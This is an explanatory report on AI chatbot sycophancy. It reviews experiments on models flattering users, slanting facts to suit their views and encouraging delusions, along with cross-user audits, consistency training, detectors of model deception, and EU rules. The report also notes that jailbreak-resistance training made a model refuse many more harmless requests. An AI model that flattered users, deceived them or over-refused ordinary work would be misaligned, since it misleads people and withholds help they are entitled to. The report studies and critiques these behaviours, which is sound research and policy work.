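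An operator could secretly use a public chatbot to tell different groups contradictory things, but none of these cases is an example of that, and it is not yet an established practice. It would be hard to discover, because companies often keep system prompts secret and each user sees only their own conversation. Google and Meta publish archives of political ads, which let reporters compare what different audiences saw, but private chats have no such archive. An operator would still risk exposure, because users sometimes get chatbots to reveal their system prompts, and a prompt with separate instructions for, say, tenants and landlords would be very embarrassing.

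A campaign might not need such a prompt. If it told a chatbot only to win over each voter, the chatbot could promise lower rents to a tenant and higher returns to a landlord because each promise suited the conversation. El and Zou's models invented details about products and candidates despite instructions to stay truthful, and a model that talks to thousands of voters separately has many more chances to contradict itself. The campaign's staff might not find out until the tenant and the landlord compared messages.

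## What tailored answers do to beliefs and public debate

Park and colleagues worry that agreeable chatbots could drive social groups apart. For this to happen, a chatbot would have to lean towards what each user already thinks, and users would have to trust it enough to check its answers less. Their beliefs would then harden, and groups that began with different beliefs would drift further apart. Nobody would notice, because each person sees only their own answers.

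Any of these steps could fail. A chatbot can flatter people without changing their minds, or make them more confident without dividing them into opposing groups.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. The researchers used 3,027 requests for everyday advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In one, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

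The models sided with the author in 51% of the forum cases. The rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. They also approved of the harmful acts 47% of the time.

The paper's headline is that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, and press reports such as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*, repeated it. The 49 is really in percentage points. On everyday advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher, at about 87%. A 48% increase would have put the models at only 58%, but even the least agreeable model was at about 77%. On the forum posts the human rate was zero, and nothing can be 49% more than zero. The headline figure appears to be the average of the three results:

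(48 + 51 + 47) / 3 ≈ 49 percentage points

The "49% more" figure therefore understates the difference on everyday advice, where the models approved more than twice as often as people did. But these rates exclude replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a clear side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies to advice questions, so it openly approved in roughly a quarter of all its replies.

Approving of someone's conduct is also different from slanting political facts to suit their politics. In the Princeton test of real ChatGPT accounts, memory moved political answers only very slightly towards the user's party.

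### Trust in an agreeable chatbot

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed for a quarrel, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot.

People rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also reported 6% to 9% more trust in the supportive chatbot and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest".

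Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how much people checked the replies, and more trust doesn't necessarily mean less checking. It is hard to look up who was right in a family quarrel anyway. The natural check is to consider the other person's side, which the supportive replies mentioned less often.

Trust may also matter less than the argument implies. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when it was labeled as AI, but it influenced their judgment just as much. General wariness of AI therefore doesn't seem to protect people from its influence. Believing that the adviser was objective did increase the reply's influence.

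### Evidence that beliefs harden

After a supportive reply, people felt more "in the right" than after a critical one. The difference was 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined quarrels and about 1 point for the real conflicts. They were also 21% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends in the imagined quarrels, and 10% less willing in the real ones. When people wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a supportive one.

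The most direct evidence on politics comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and people more certain of them, while a disagreeable chatbot did the reverse. The one-sided choice of facts caused the shift in attitudes, and the validation only made the chat more enjoyable. A chatbot that still chose facts one-sidedly without complimenting users could therefore do just as much harm.

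Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy* explains that the sycophantic chatbot in these experiments had instructions to validate people's beliefs. Another group talked to a chatbot without such instructions. A later paper by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann reports that standard models had no effect on attitudes.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, did find an effect from an ordinary chatbot. They asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". After each guess, a chatbot showed another set of numbers that fitted the true rule. If it answered "goes up by two" with 8-10-12, the participant learned nothing new but felt confirmed.

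| How the chatbot chose the next numbers | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1, given no instructions on how to choose, had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm every guess. It said nothing false, but its players still ended up more confident and usually wrong. However, the experiment didn't include people who worked alone. Earlier research on this puzzle found that people on their own also mostly try numbers that fit their guess, so the chatbot may have reproduced an existing habit rather than made it worse.

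### An experiment in which opposed groups moved closer

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included the missing comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest in shares, and whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding.

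The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Yet the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chatbot, the two groups' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the conversations narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth.

Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the groups to move apart. Economists and computer scientists were about equally wrong. The survey drew attention to sycophancy just before the question, which may have led more researchers to predict divergence.

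The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Three of the decisions were yes-or-no choices, where any added randomness tends to bring two groups closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with a measure of how certain people were, the effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations. The estimates still showed convergence in 25 of the 30 decisions. The groups showed some sign of moving apart in only one decision, which was how much to pay for two bags of coffee.

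When the researchers made the chatbot sycophantic by telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning, the supportive share rose to 77% and the convergence almost disappeared. Even then, the groups didn't end up further apart than people who had no chatbot.

People also found this more sycophantic version slightly less useful and were slightly less likely to choose it again. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot, but the alternative there was a chatbot that criticised people. Users may like some support without always wanting more. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 102 other models. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but they had not become more sycophantic since 2024.

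### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | What people judged | Chatbot tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Their own part in a quarrel | Supportive | A critical chatbot | Surer they were right |
| Rathje and colleagues | Political issues | Told to validate | Ordinary and disagreeable chatbots | More extreme and certain |
| Batista and Griffiths | A number rule | Ordinary | Random examples | More confident, fewer correct |
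| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions | Ordinary | No chatbot | Opposed groups moved closer |

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the comparison group. Suppose people who get no advice rate themselves 5 out of 7 for being in the right. If a supportive chatbot leaves them at 5 and a critical one lowers them to 4, the difference is 1 point, even though the supportive chatbot changed nothing. Cheng and colleagues found a difference of about that size for real conflicts. They had no neutral group because people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. Their experiments are good evidence that a critical chatbot would lead to more apologies than a supportive one, but they can't show that people would be better off asking nobody.

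The tasks also differ in how much useful information a chatbot can give. It can explain how a tax schedule works or point out a risk that an investor has missed, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more accurate in the decisions that had a correct answer. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, so it can add little except an opinion. In the number game, it could have helped a lot by explaining the rule, but its role was to show examples.

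People can also become more certain without becoming more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident that they had made the best decision, even as the two groups' decisions moved closer together. Researchers who measured only confidence might have reported the same conversations as a warning sign.

The evidence suggests that an ordinary chatbot's information outweighs its flattery for most practical questions. The evidence is much less reassuring for questions tied to a person's identity or self-image. Only a few of the 30 decisions resembled political disputes, and Conlon and Schwardmann say the results may differ for such subjects.

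### A simple model of slant and evidence

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a slanted adviser can still bring people together. Ann thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true, and Ben thinks it is 40% likely. In odds, the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, Ann is at 1.5 and Ben at about 0.67. Each answer they hear multiplies the odds by 1.2 in favour of the side they already lean to. After five answers, Ann's odds are:

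1.5 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 3.7

That is a probability of about 79%, and Ben is down to 21%.

Now suppose the claim is true and each answer also contains real evidence, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 for both Ann and Ben. Each answer then multiplies Ann's odds by 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 and Ben's by 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. Both move towards the truth, but Ben moves more slowly.

| Answers heard | Slant only: Ann and Ben | Gap | Slant and evidence: Ann and Ben | Gap |
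|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% and 40% | 20 points | 60% and 40% | 20 points |
| 5 | 79% and 21% | 58 points | 97% and 67% | 30 points |
| 10 | 90% and 10% | 81 points | 99.8% and 86% | 14 points |

When the answers include evidence, the gap widens to about 33 points after three answers and then closes. A short experiment could therefore show polarisation that would disappear in a longer one. The gap closes only because the evidence outweighs the slant. If the slant were 1.6 instead of 1.2, each answer would move Ben away from the truth.

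Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users may also correct for the slant. If Ann and Ben both expected the factor of 1.2 and discounted it, they would be only 8 points apart after five answers. In the experiment, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. This fits the explanation, although frequent users may differ in other ways.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who follow the laws of probability perfectly and start out undecided. In each of 100 rounds, the user stated a view, the chatbot replied and the user updated their belief. Almost no users became 99% sure of something false when the chatbot was impartial. When it always said whatever best supported the user's latest statement, true or not, half became 99% sure of something false and the other half became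 just as sure of the truth.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements made false certainty rarer but didn't prevent it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users also helped but didn't solve the problem. Warned users spotted a chatbot that flattered them constantly, but had more trouble with one that flattered them only some of the time.

United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* overstates this work by describing it as proof that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed". Even in the worst case, half of the simulated users ended up believing the truth. The simulation shows that careful reasoning isn't a complete defence against a selective source, but it gives no estimate of how many real users are at risk.

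### Minutes and months

The conversations in these experiments lasted minutes, but people consult the same chatbot for months, and the slant may grow in that time. In research reported by Penn State, long conversations and stored details about users made chatbots more likely to agree with them. Dana Calacci, who studies AI's social effects at Penn State, says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that she thinks of the effect as "compounded over time".

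But the effects of tailored answers don't necessarily compound. In the political persuasion experiments, about a third of the change in opinion remained after a month, so a single conversation has only a modest lasting effect. People who use an AI system daily could be influenced again before the effect fades, but they could also learn to discount the flattery or come across enough facts to correct their first impressions. Experiments that last a few minutes can't show which of these effects is strongest.

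Even lasting changes in individuals would not necessarily divide society. If a chatbot tells each of two quarrelling sisters that she is right, it may harm their family without polarising the electorate. Tailored answers would drive political groups apart only if many people on each side asked about the same disputed subjects and got answers that favoured their own side. To measure this effect, researchers would have to follow people on both sides for months and compare them with similar people who used either no chatbot or one that had no information about them.

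### How chatbots differ from partisan news and ranked feeds

People could find information that fit their beliefs long before chatbots. Batista and Griffiths cite research on search engines, which found that people who suspect caffeine is harmful tend to search for its risks rather than its effects in general. The results match the search and confirm the suspicion, and people don't notice that their own wording caused this. Partisan newspapers and social media feeds also give people much of what they already believe. Chatbots differ from these sources mainly in who else can see the answer.

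| Source | Who sees it | Who can dispute it | What happens after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan newspaper or channel | Its whole audience, and its critics | Rivals, experts, the people it covers | It can publish a correction for the same audience |
| Ranked social media feed | Many people see each post, but only the user sees the selection | Anyone who sees the post | The author can correct it, or the platform can label it |
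| Chatbot | Usually only the user | Usually only the user | The company can change later answers |

When a newspaper misquotes a senator, her staff can complain the same morning, but they may never find out that a chatbot has misquoted her to 10,000 people in 10,000 different wordings. Each user would have to catch the error alone, and many won't suspect one. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased.

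Because these answers are private, a lack of complaints doesn't prove that all is well. Privacy isn't evidence of harm, though, since accurate answers are just as private as slanted ones. Publicity also helps less than one might hope, since viewers of a partisan channel may still believe what it broadcasts even though everyone can see it.

Chatbots can also make it easier to hear the other side. A user can ask for its best argument and get it in seconds, whereas a newspaper reader can't ask the editor for one. The sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment devoted 38% of its considerations to the side the user wasn't leaning towards, even without being asked. Whether chatbots make public debate worse therefore depends partly on what they replace. Someone who gives up a fiercely partisan channel for a mildly agreeable chatbot may hear more from the other side, while someone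 who gives up an encyclopedia or a blunt friend may hear less.

Tailored answers remain hard to correct once people have received them. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, people began to get different answers, but the withdrawal did not help those who had already acted on the earlier advice.

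## Testing for inconsistent answers and training them away

Discovering that a chatbot treats two users differently requires comparing their conversations. Suppose it tells a nurse that tariffs have raised prices and a farmer that they have protected factory jobs. Both answers may be accurate, and neither user has a reason to complain. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with political slant, where each caveat or choice of emphasis may be defensible by itself and the bias shows only across many answers. Researchers therefore need a cross-user audit, in which they put the same question to a system as different users and compare the answers.

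### Three ways to run an audit

| Design | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Invented users, sent straight to the model | Thousands of users who differ in a single trait | The product's own instructions, memory and tools |
| Test accounts in the real product | The chatbot that people actually use | A real person's history with it |
| Sessions donated by real users | Real memory and habits | People who won't take part |

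The cheapest way to test for inconsistent answers is to invent users. Researchers write a short description of each user and send it with the question through an API, which lets software use a model directly. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran tests with 2,700 fictional users this way. But a model may behave differently inside a product than it does through an API.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They had an AI system play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half on the ChatGPT website and half through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, through the API as on the website. With GPT-5 the difference was much smaller, and the website showed more harmful behaviour than the API, so researchers can't apply a standard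 correction to API results.

The API results also changed over time. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour (such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting professional help). By October, it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour, by a similar margin. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and access method, and the human graders agreed only moderately. But an audit can clearly go out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

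*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs than through the chatbot interfaces. Adding publicly circulated system prompts to make the APIs behave like the products didn't reliably close the gap.

Test accounts avoid the problem, but they are slow. Kirgis and colleagues had assistants copy every message by hand, and Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours to stay within the companies' limits. Both teams also kept memory out of their tests. Researchers could give a test account some history by using it to chat for a few weeks, but they would have to guess what a real user's history looks like.

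Only donated sessions include that history. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, whose audit found a small slant towards users' own parties, let participants read every answer and hide any part before sharing it. This protects their privacy, but they may hide the most personal parts. Because real users differ in many ways at once, the researchers compared each account's answers with memory on and off. They could see whether memory changed an answer, but not which stored detail changed it.

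The designs work best together. Researchers can test a model with invented users to find the questions on which its answers vary most, then ask volunteers to try those questions from their own accounts.

### A measure of inconsistency

The Princeton researchers allowed for the ordinary variation between repeated answers when they measured the effect of memory. An audit that compares users can do the same:

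inconsistency = average gap between answers to different users − average gap between repeated answers to the same user

Suppose the nurse and the farmer each ask about tariffs three times, and a judge rates the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). The nurse's answers score −1, −1 and 0, and the farmer's score 0, 0 and +1. There are nine ways to pair one of her answers with one of his, and the average gap is 1 point. The average gap between two answers to the same person is about 0.67. The inconsistency is:

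1 − 0.67 ≈ 0.33 points

Six answers are far too few to rule out chance. There are 20 ways to split these six ratings into two groups of three, and 8 of them give an inconsistency of at least 0.33, so chance alone would produce a result this large 40% of the time.

The measure is also better at detecting a difference than at showing its size. The farmer's average rating is one point to the right of the nurse's, but the inconsistency is only a third of a point, because random variation already creates large gaps between ratings and the shift in the average widens them by less than its full size. An audit should therefore also report each group's average, which shows both the size and the direction of the slant.

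The repeated answers must come from the same product as the rest. Wang and colleagues found that chatbots were 2.1 percentage points less consistent than APIs from one attempt to the next. If researchers estimated ordinary variation through the API, they would subtract too little and mistake some of the chatbot's randomness for tailoring.

### Judging the answers

A large audit produces thousands of answers, so researchers usually have AI models rate them. These models may be politically biased. A constant bias does little harm, because a model that rates every answer half a point too far left still measures the gap between two answers correctly. A model that detects omitted facts on one side but misses them on the other is a more serious problem.

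Using judges from different companies helps only if they don't miss the same errors. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a model had treated two sides evenly, while human raters in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. But two judges can agree and both be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Researchers can test a judge by swapping the party names in an answer and checking whether its rating changes sign.

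The judge must also distinguish fair adaptation, such as giving voters in different states different deadlines, from contradiction and one-sided selection of facts. The cleanest test changes only the user's political party, not their job, education or where they live, since party is rarely a good reason to give someone different facts.

OpenAI sets a different limit, saying that ChatGPT's personalisation settings "don't change the facts" and only affect how it communicates them. That rule is sensible for tone, but it doesn't cover which facts the chatbot includes, and the slant in the Princeton audit seemed to come mostly from emphasis.

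Refusals need to be counted separately. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models legally equivalent scenarios about different countries and, like the measure above, compared the main result with a control. The two models with the largest bias, both from the Qwen3.5 family, rejected a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. Their scores improved substantially when pairs with refusals or rejected premises were excluded. Much of the difference was therefore in whether the models would answer at all, which a single bias score would have hidden.

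### How companies test for political bias

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A model scores well if its two answers show similar effort, depth and evidence. In the November 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

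OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from an emotional left-wing version to an emotional right-wing one. Another model checks the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and language that amplifies the user's anger. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. It did well on neutral questions and worse on emotional ones, especially those from the left.

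OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show any sign of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate for political answers must be higher. Users send billions of prompts a day, and 0.01% of two billion answers would be 200,000 biased answers a day.

These tests can be criticised because the companies ran them on their own models. They chose the questions, the definition of bias and the judge, which was Claude in Anthropic's main test and GPT-5 in OpenAI's. They also had a political reason to want good scores. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". Anthropic used a system prompt to instruct Claude to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. However, it ranked two competitors above its own models and published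 its questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test.

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, did so in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 90%, but Grok 4.3 scored only 53%, far below Grok 4's result in Anthropic's test. The judge and the set-up had also changed, so Grok may not have become that much worse. Another outside group used Anthropic's grading instructions in several languages, and *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that models' neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. Anthropic has also kept testing its own models. According to the summary of its June 2026 report on Fable 5, the model performs similarly to Anthropic's previous models on prompts about bias and integrity.

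The definition of bias affects scores at least as much as who grades the answers. Phan and colleagues also compared the framing of answers to matched requests, such as one for criticism of Christianity and one for criticism of Islam. GPT-5.5 listed the harms of Christianity at length but refused what it called a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms. It scored 38% on this stricter test, compared with 90% on Anthropic's test.

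Neither company's test is a cross-user audit, which keeps the question the same and changes the person asking. Such an audit is needed to detect a chatbot that tells everyone what they want to hear, because that chatbot could get a perfect score on paired prompts by writing a strong essay for whichever side the user prefers.

### Consistency training

If a model answers correctly when it has no information about the user's opinion, developers can train it to give the same answer when it does. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this at Google DeepMind. The method has four steps:

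1. Take a clean question, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5, (B) 4".
2. Have the model answer it, and save the answer.
3. Add an irrelevant cue to the question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
4. Train the model to give the saved answer to the question with the cue.

No person has to write the correct answers, because the model supplies its own. Training at the level of outputs minimises this quantity, known as the loss:

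loss = −ln P(saved answer | question with the cue)

P is the probability that the model gives the saved answer despite the cue. The loss is about 0.92 when P is 40%, and it falls to about 0.11 if training raises P to 90%. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the general form, which sums this loss over every version of the question that contains a cue.

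The other version of the method works on internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads a text. Training makes the activations for the question with the cue resemble those that the original model had for the clean question:

loss = average of (activations with the cue − original activations without it)²

The average covers the model's layers and the text that both versions share after the cue. Irpan and colleagues first tested whether this could work by copying the clean activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read a question with a cue. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

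Researchers trained five models and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with and without a user suggesting a wrong answer.

| Model | Avoided the wrong answer: before, output training, activation training | Exam score without a cue: before, output training, activation training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9%, 61.7%, 64.0% | 61.0%, 61.6%, 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4%, 80.0%, 82.4% | 76.9%, 78.7%, 77.7% |
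| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1%, 74.0%, 73.3% | 65.9%, 66.0%, 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8%, 79.5%, 80.1% | 81.4%, 82.3%, 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 89.2%, 86.7% | 90.3%, 89.1%, 87.8% |

The four Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points, mostly without doing worse on the exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one of the five that powered a major commercial product, improved much less. Output training improved it by 3.2 points but lowered its exam score by 1.2, while activation training lowered its exam score by 2.5 points with no clear improvement.

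The saved answers have to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its exam score fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic. The same method can make a model too cautious. The researchers used it to train Gemini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. The success rate on one set of attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless requests Gemini answered on one test fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Those requests were chosen to look harmful, so ordinary users would notice less of a change.

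### What later experiments found

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, think the original method teaches models to copy particular sentences. In their version, at every step of training, the model writes its own answer to the question with the cue. A frozen copy of the original model, given the question without the cue, then scores each word by how likely the copy would have been to write it. Across three models, the trained models followed users' wrong suggestions 8.1% of the time, compared with 15.4% before training and 11.2% with the older output method. The new version also largely avoided the older method's side effects, which included a 28-point drop on a mathematics test.

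However, users are sometimes right. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four training methods on two small models and found that correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This is unsurprising, because a model can satisfy the training perfectly by ignoring the user's opinion. Ignoring a bare "I think it's B" does little harm if the model already has the right answer, but otherwise the model loses a useful hint.

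The position of the cue also mattered. Gupta and colleagues put every cue before the question during training. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, the two methods that work on a model's internals removed less than a tenth of the cue's harmful effect. In real conversations, people often object after reading an answer, so a developer who trained only on early cues might miss much of the problem.

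Phan and colleagues applied the idea to politics. They rewarded Qwen3-14B, a model that anyone can download, for answers that were both balanced and helpful, because rewarding balance alone would encourage it to hedge everything, while helpfulness alone would encourage it to argue for whatever the prompt requested. On questions chosen to train balance, they multiplied the two scores, so an evasive answer earned little or nothing however balanced it was. After about 1,000 training prompts, the model's score for balanced framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score on Anthropic's even-handedness test rose from 82% to 98%. They used Gemini as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 in the final test, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to score well with one judge.

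But "balanced" here means halfway between a left-wing and a right-wing example that Gemini wrote for each topic. If those examples are lopsided, the midpoint will be too. The training also consisted mainly of single questions on American and Western topics. Phan and colleagues suggest using the same approach against sycophancy, with flattering and contrarian examples instead, but they haven't tested it. The other experiments used exam questions with suggested answers. None of this shows that consistency training would stop a chatbot from slanting political news to suit the user's job or party, as stored in its memory.

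### When consistency is the wrong goal

Consistency training does not ensure accuracy, because a model can consistently give everyone the same wrong answer. The method relies on the clean answer being good, and Irpan and colleagues had to filter their jailbreak data to make sure it was. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the training can amplify sycophancy. One likely reason is that sycophantic answers follow much the same pattern of praise and validation every time, so training reinforces the flattery in a model that already flatters people. Developers therefore need to test accuracy as well as consistency, before and after training.

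Many users also want answers tailored to them, and a chatbot should remember a nut allergy that a user has mentioned. Developers have to decide which cues the model should ignore for which questions. A user's political party shouldn't change the model's account of how tariffs have affected prices, but it may be relevant if the user asks which candidates share their views.

Outsiders can't easily check how a company has drawn this line, because they can't see what a chatbot has stored about a user or which parts of it reached the model. A company could let users rerun a question without any personal information and compare the two answers. Each user would need to repeat this many times to distinguish a small slant from random variation, but researchers could combine the results from thousands of volunteers.

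### Telling falsehood from error inside a model

Comparing answers can show that one of them is wrong, but not whether the model had the right information and said something else. Chen and colleagues' survey of AI deception describes detectors that look for this difference in a model's activations, for instance by finding patterns that appear when it deceives and not when it is honest. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1 makes a similar distinction. It treats the model's greater willingness to assert claims it knows to be false, when a system prompt asks for them, separately from its tendency to guess at facts it doesn't know. But to test a detector, researchers need examples in which they are sure what the model believed, and a model's beliefs, if it has any, can change with the wording of a question. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026)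 notes that there is less agreement on standard detectors for sycophancy than for hallucination. A detector may therefore give investigators a reason to look more closely at an answer, but it isn't yet good evidence that the model lied. It would also be of little use against an answer that misleads through emphasis, because every statement in it may be true.

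## Laws and safeguards outside the model

The main EU and US rules on AI deal with harmful techniques, undisclosed use of AI, fake media in elections and money lost to scams. None of them requires a chatbot to give two people the same answer, so they cover some kinds of deception much better than others.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI since 2 February 2025, including some "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". In its guidelines on the ban, the European Commission sets out four conditions, and a case has to meet all of them:

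1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The deception does not have to be intentional. The Commission notes that a system can learn to manipulate people because manipulation wins approval from human raters, or to deceive them because deception improves its performance. The Commission also gives the example of a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

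Suppose a chatbot that has learned to agree with its users tells a man that a supplement cures anxiety, and he stops taking his prescribed medicine and becomes seriously ill. This could meet all four conditions. The company might reply that the answer was a hallucination. The guidelines generally don't treat hallucinations as a deceptive technique if the company warned users, built in safeguards and didn't intend the system for sensitive areas such as health or elections. A cross-user audit could help answer that defence, because if the chatbot praised the supplement only to users who already believed in it, the error was probably not random.

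The ban is much less useful against a chatbot that tells a nurse and a farmer different things about tariffs. The main obstacle is the ban's threshold of "significant harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines recognise financial, physical and psychological harm, and that political targeting could significantly affect citizens without meeting that threshold. The chatbot's statements could also all be true, but this is a lesser obstacle because the Commission cites an EU court ruling that even accurate information can mislead. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high.

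EU data protection law may fit this case better. It requires companies to use personal data fairly, and the Future of Privacy Forum explains that this rules out unexpected or misleading uses. A user who once mentioned a trade union probably doesn't expect the chatbot to use that to choose which facts about tariffs to present. But someone would first have to discover the slant, and a regulator would then have to accept this argument.

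### What the EU asks of the most advanced models

A separate code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), covers the models that chatbots are built on and describes how companies can manage the risks of the most advanced ones. The code is voluntary, as its drafters say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but companies can use it to comply with binding duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

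Companies that sign must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk and reassess the model. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, adds that companies must write scenarios of how each risk could develop, and that the wider list of risks includes harm to democratic processes.

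A company could therefore write and test for a scenario in which its chatbot slants political facts to suit millions of users. These requirements don't oblige it to choose that scenario, though, and a company testing for mass manipulation could easily miss a shift as small as the one the Princeton researchers found in ChatGPT.

Park and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, under which any AI system capable of deception would count as at least "high risk" and so require risk assessments, record-keeping and human oversight. That would cover every major chatbot. The AI Act instead classifies systems mainly by their purpose, and its high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote. A chatbot that a party builds to persuade voters would probably count as high-risk, but ChatGPT would not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the requirements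 for high-risk systems like the party's chatbot from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### American action on flattery and political slant

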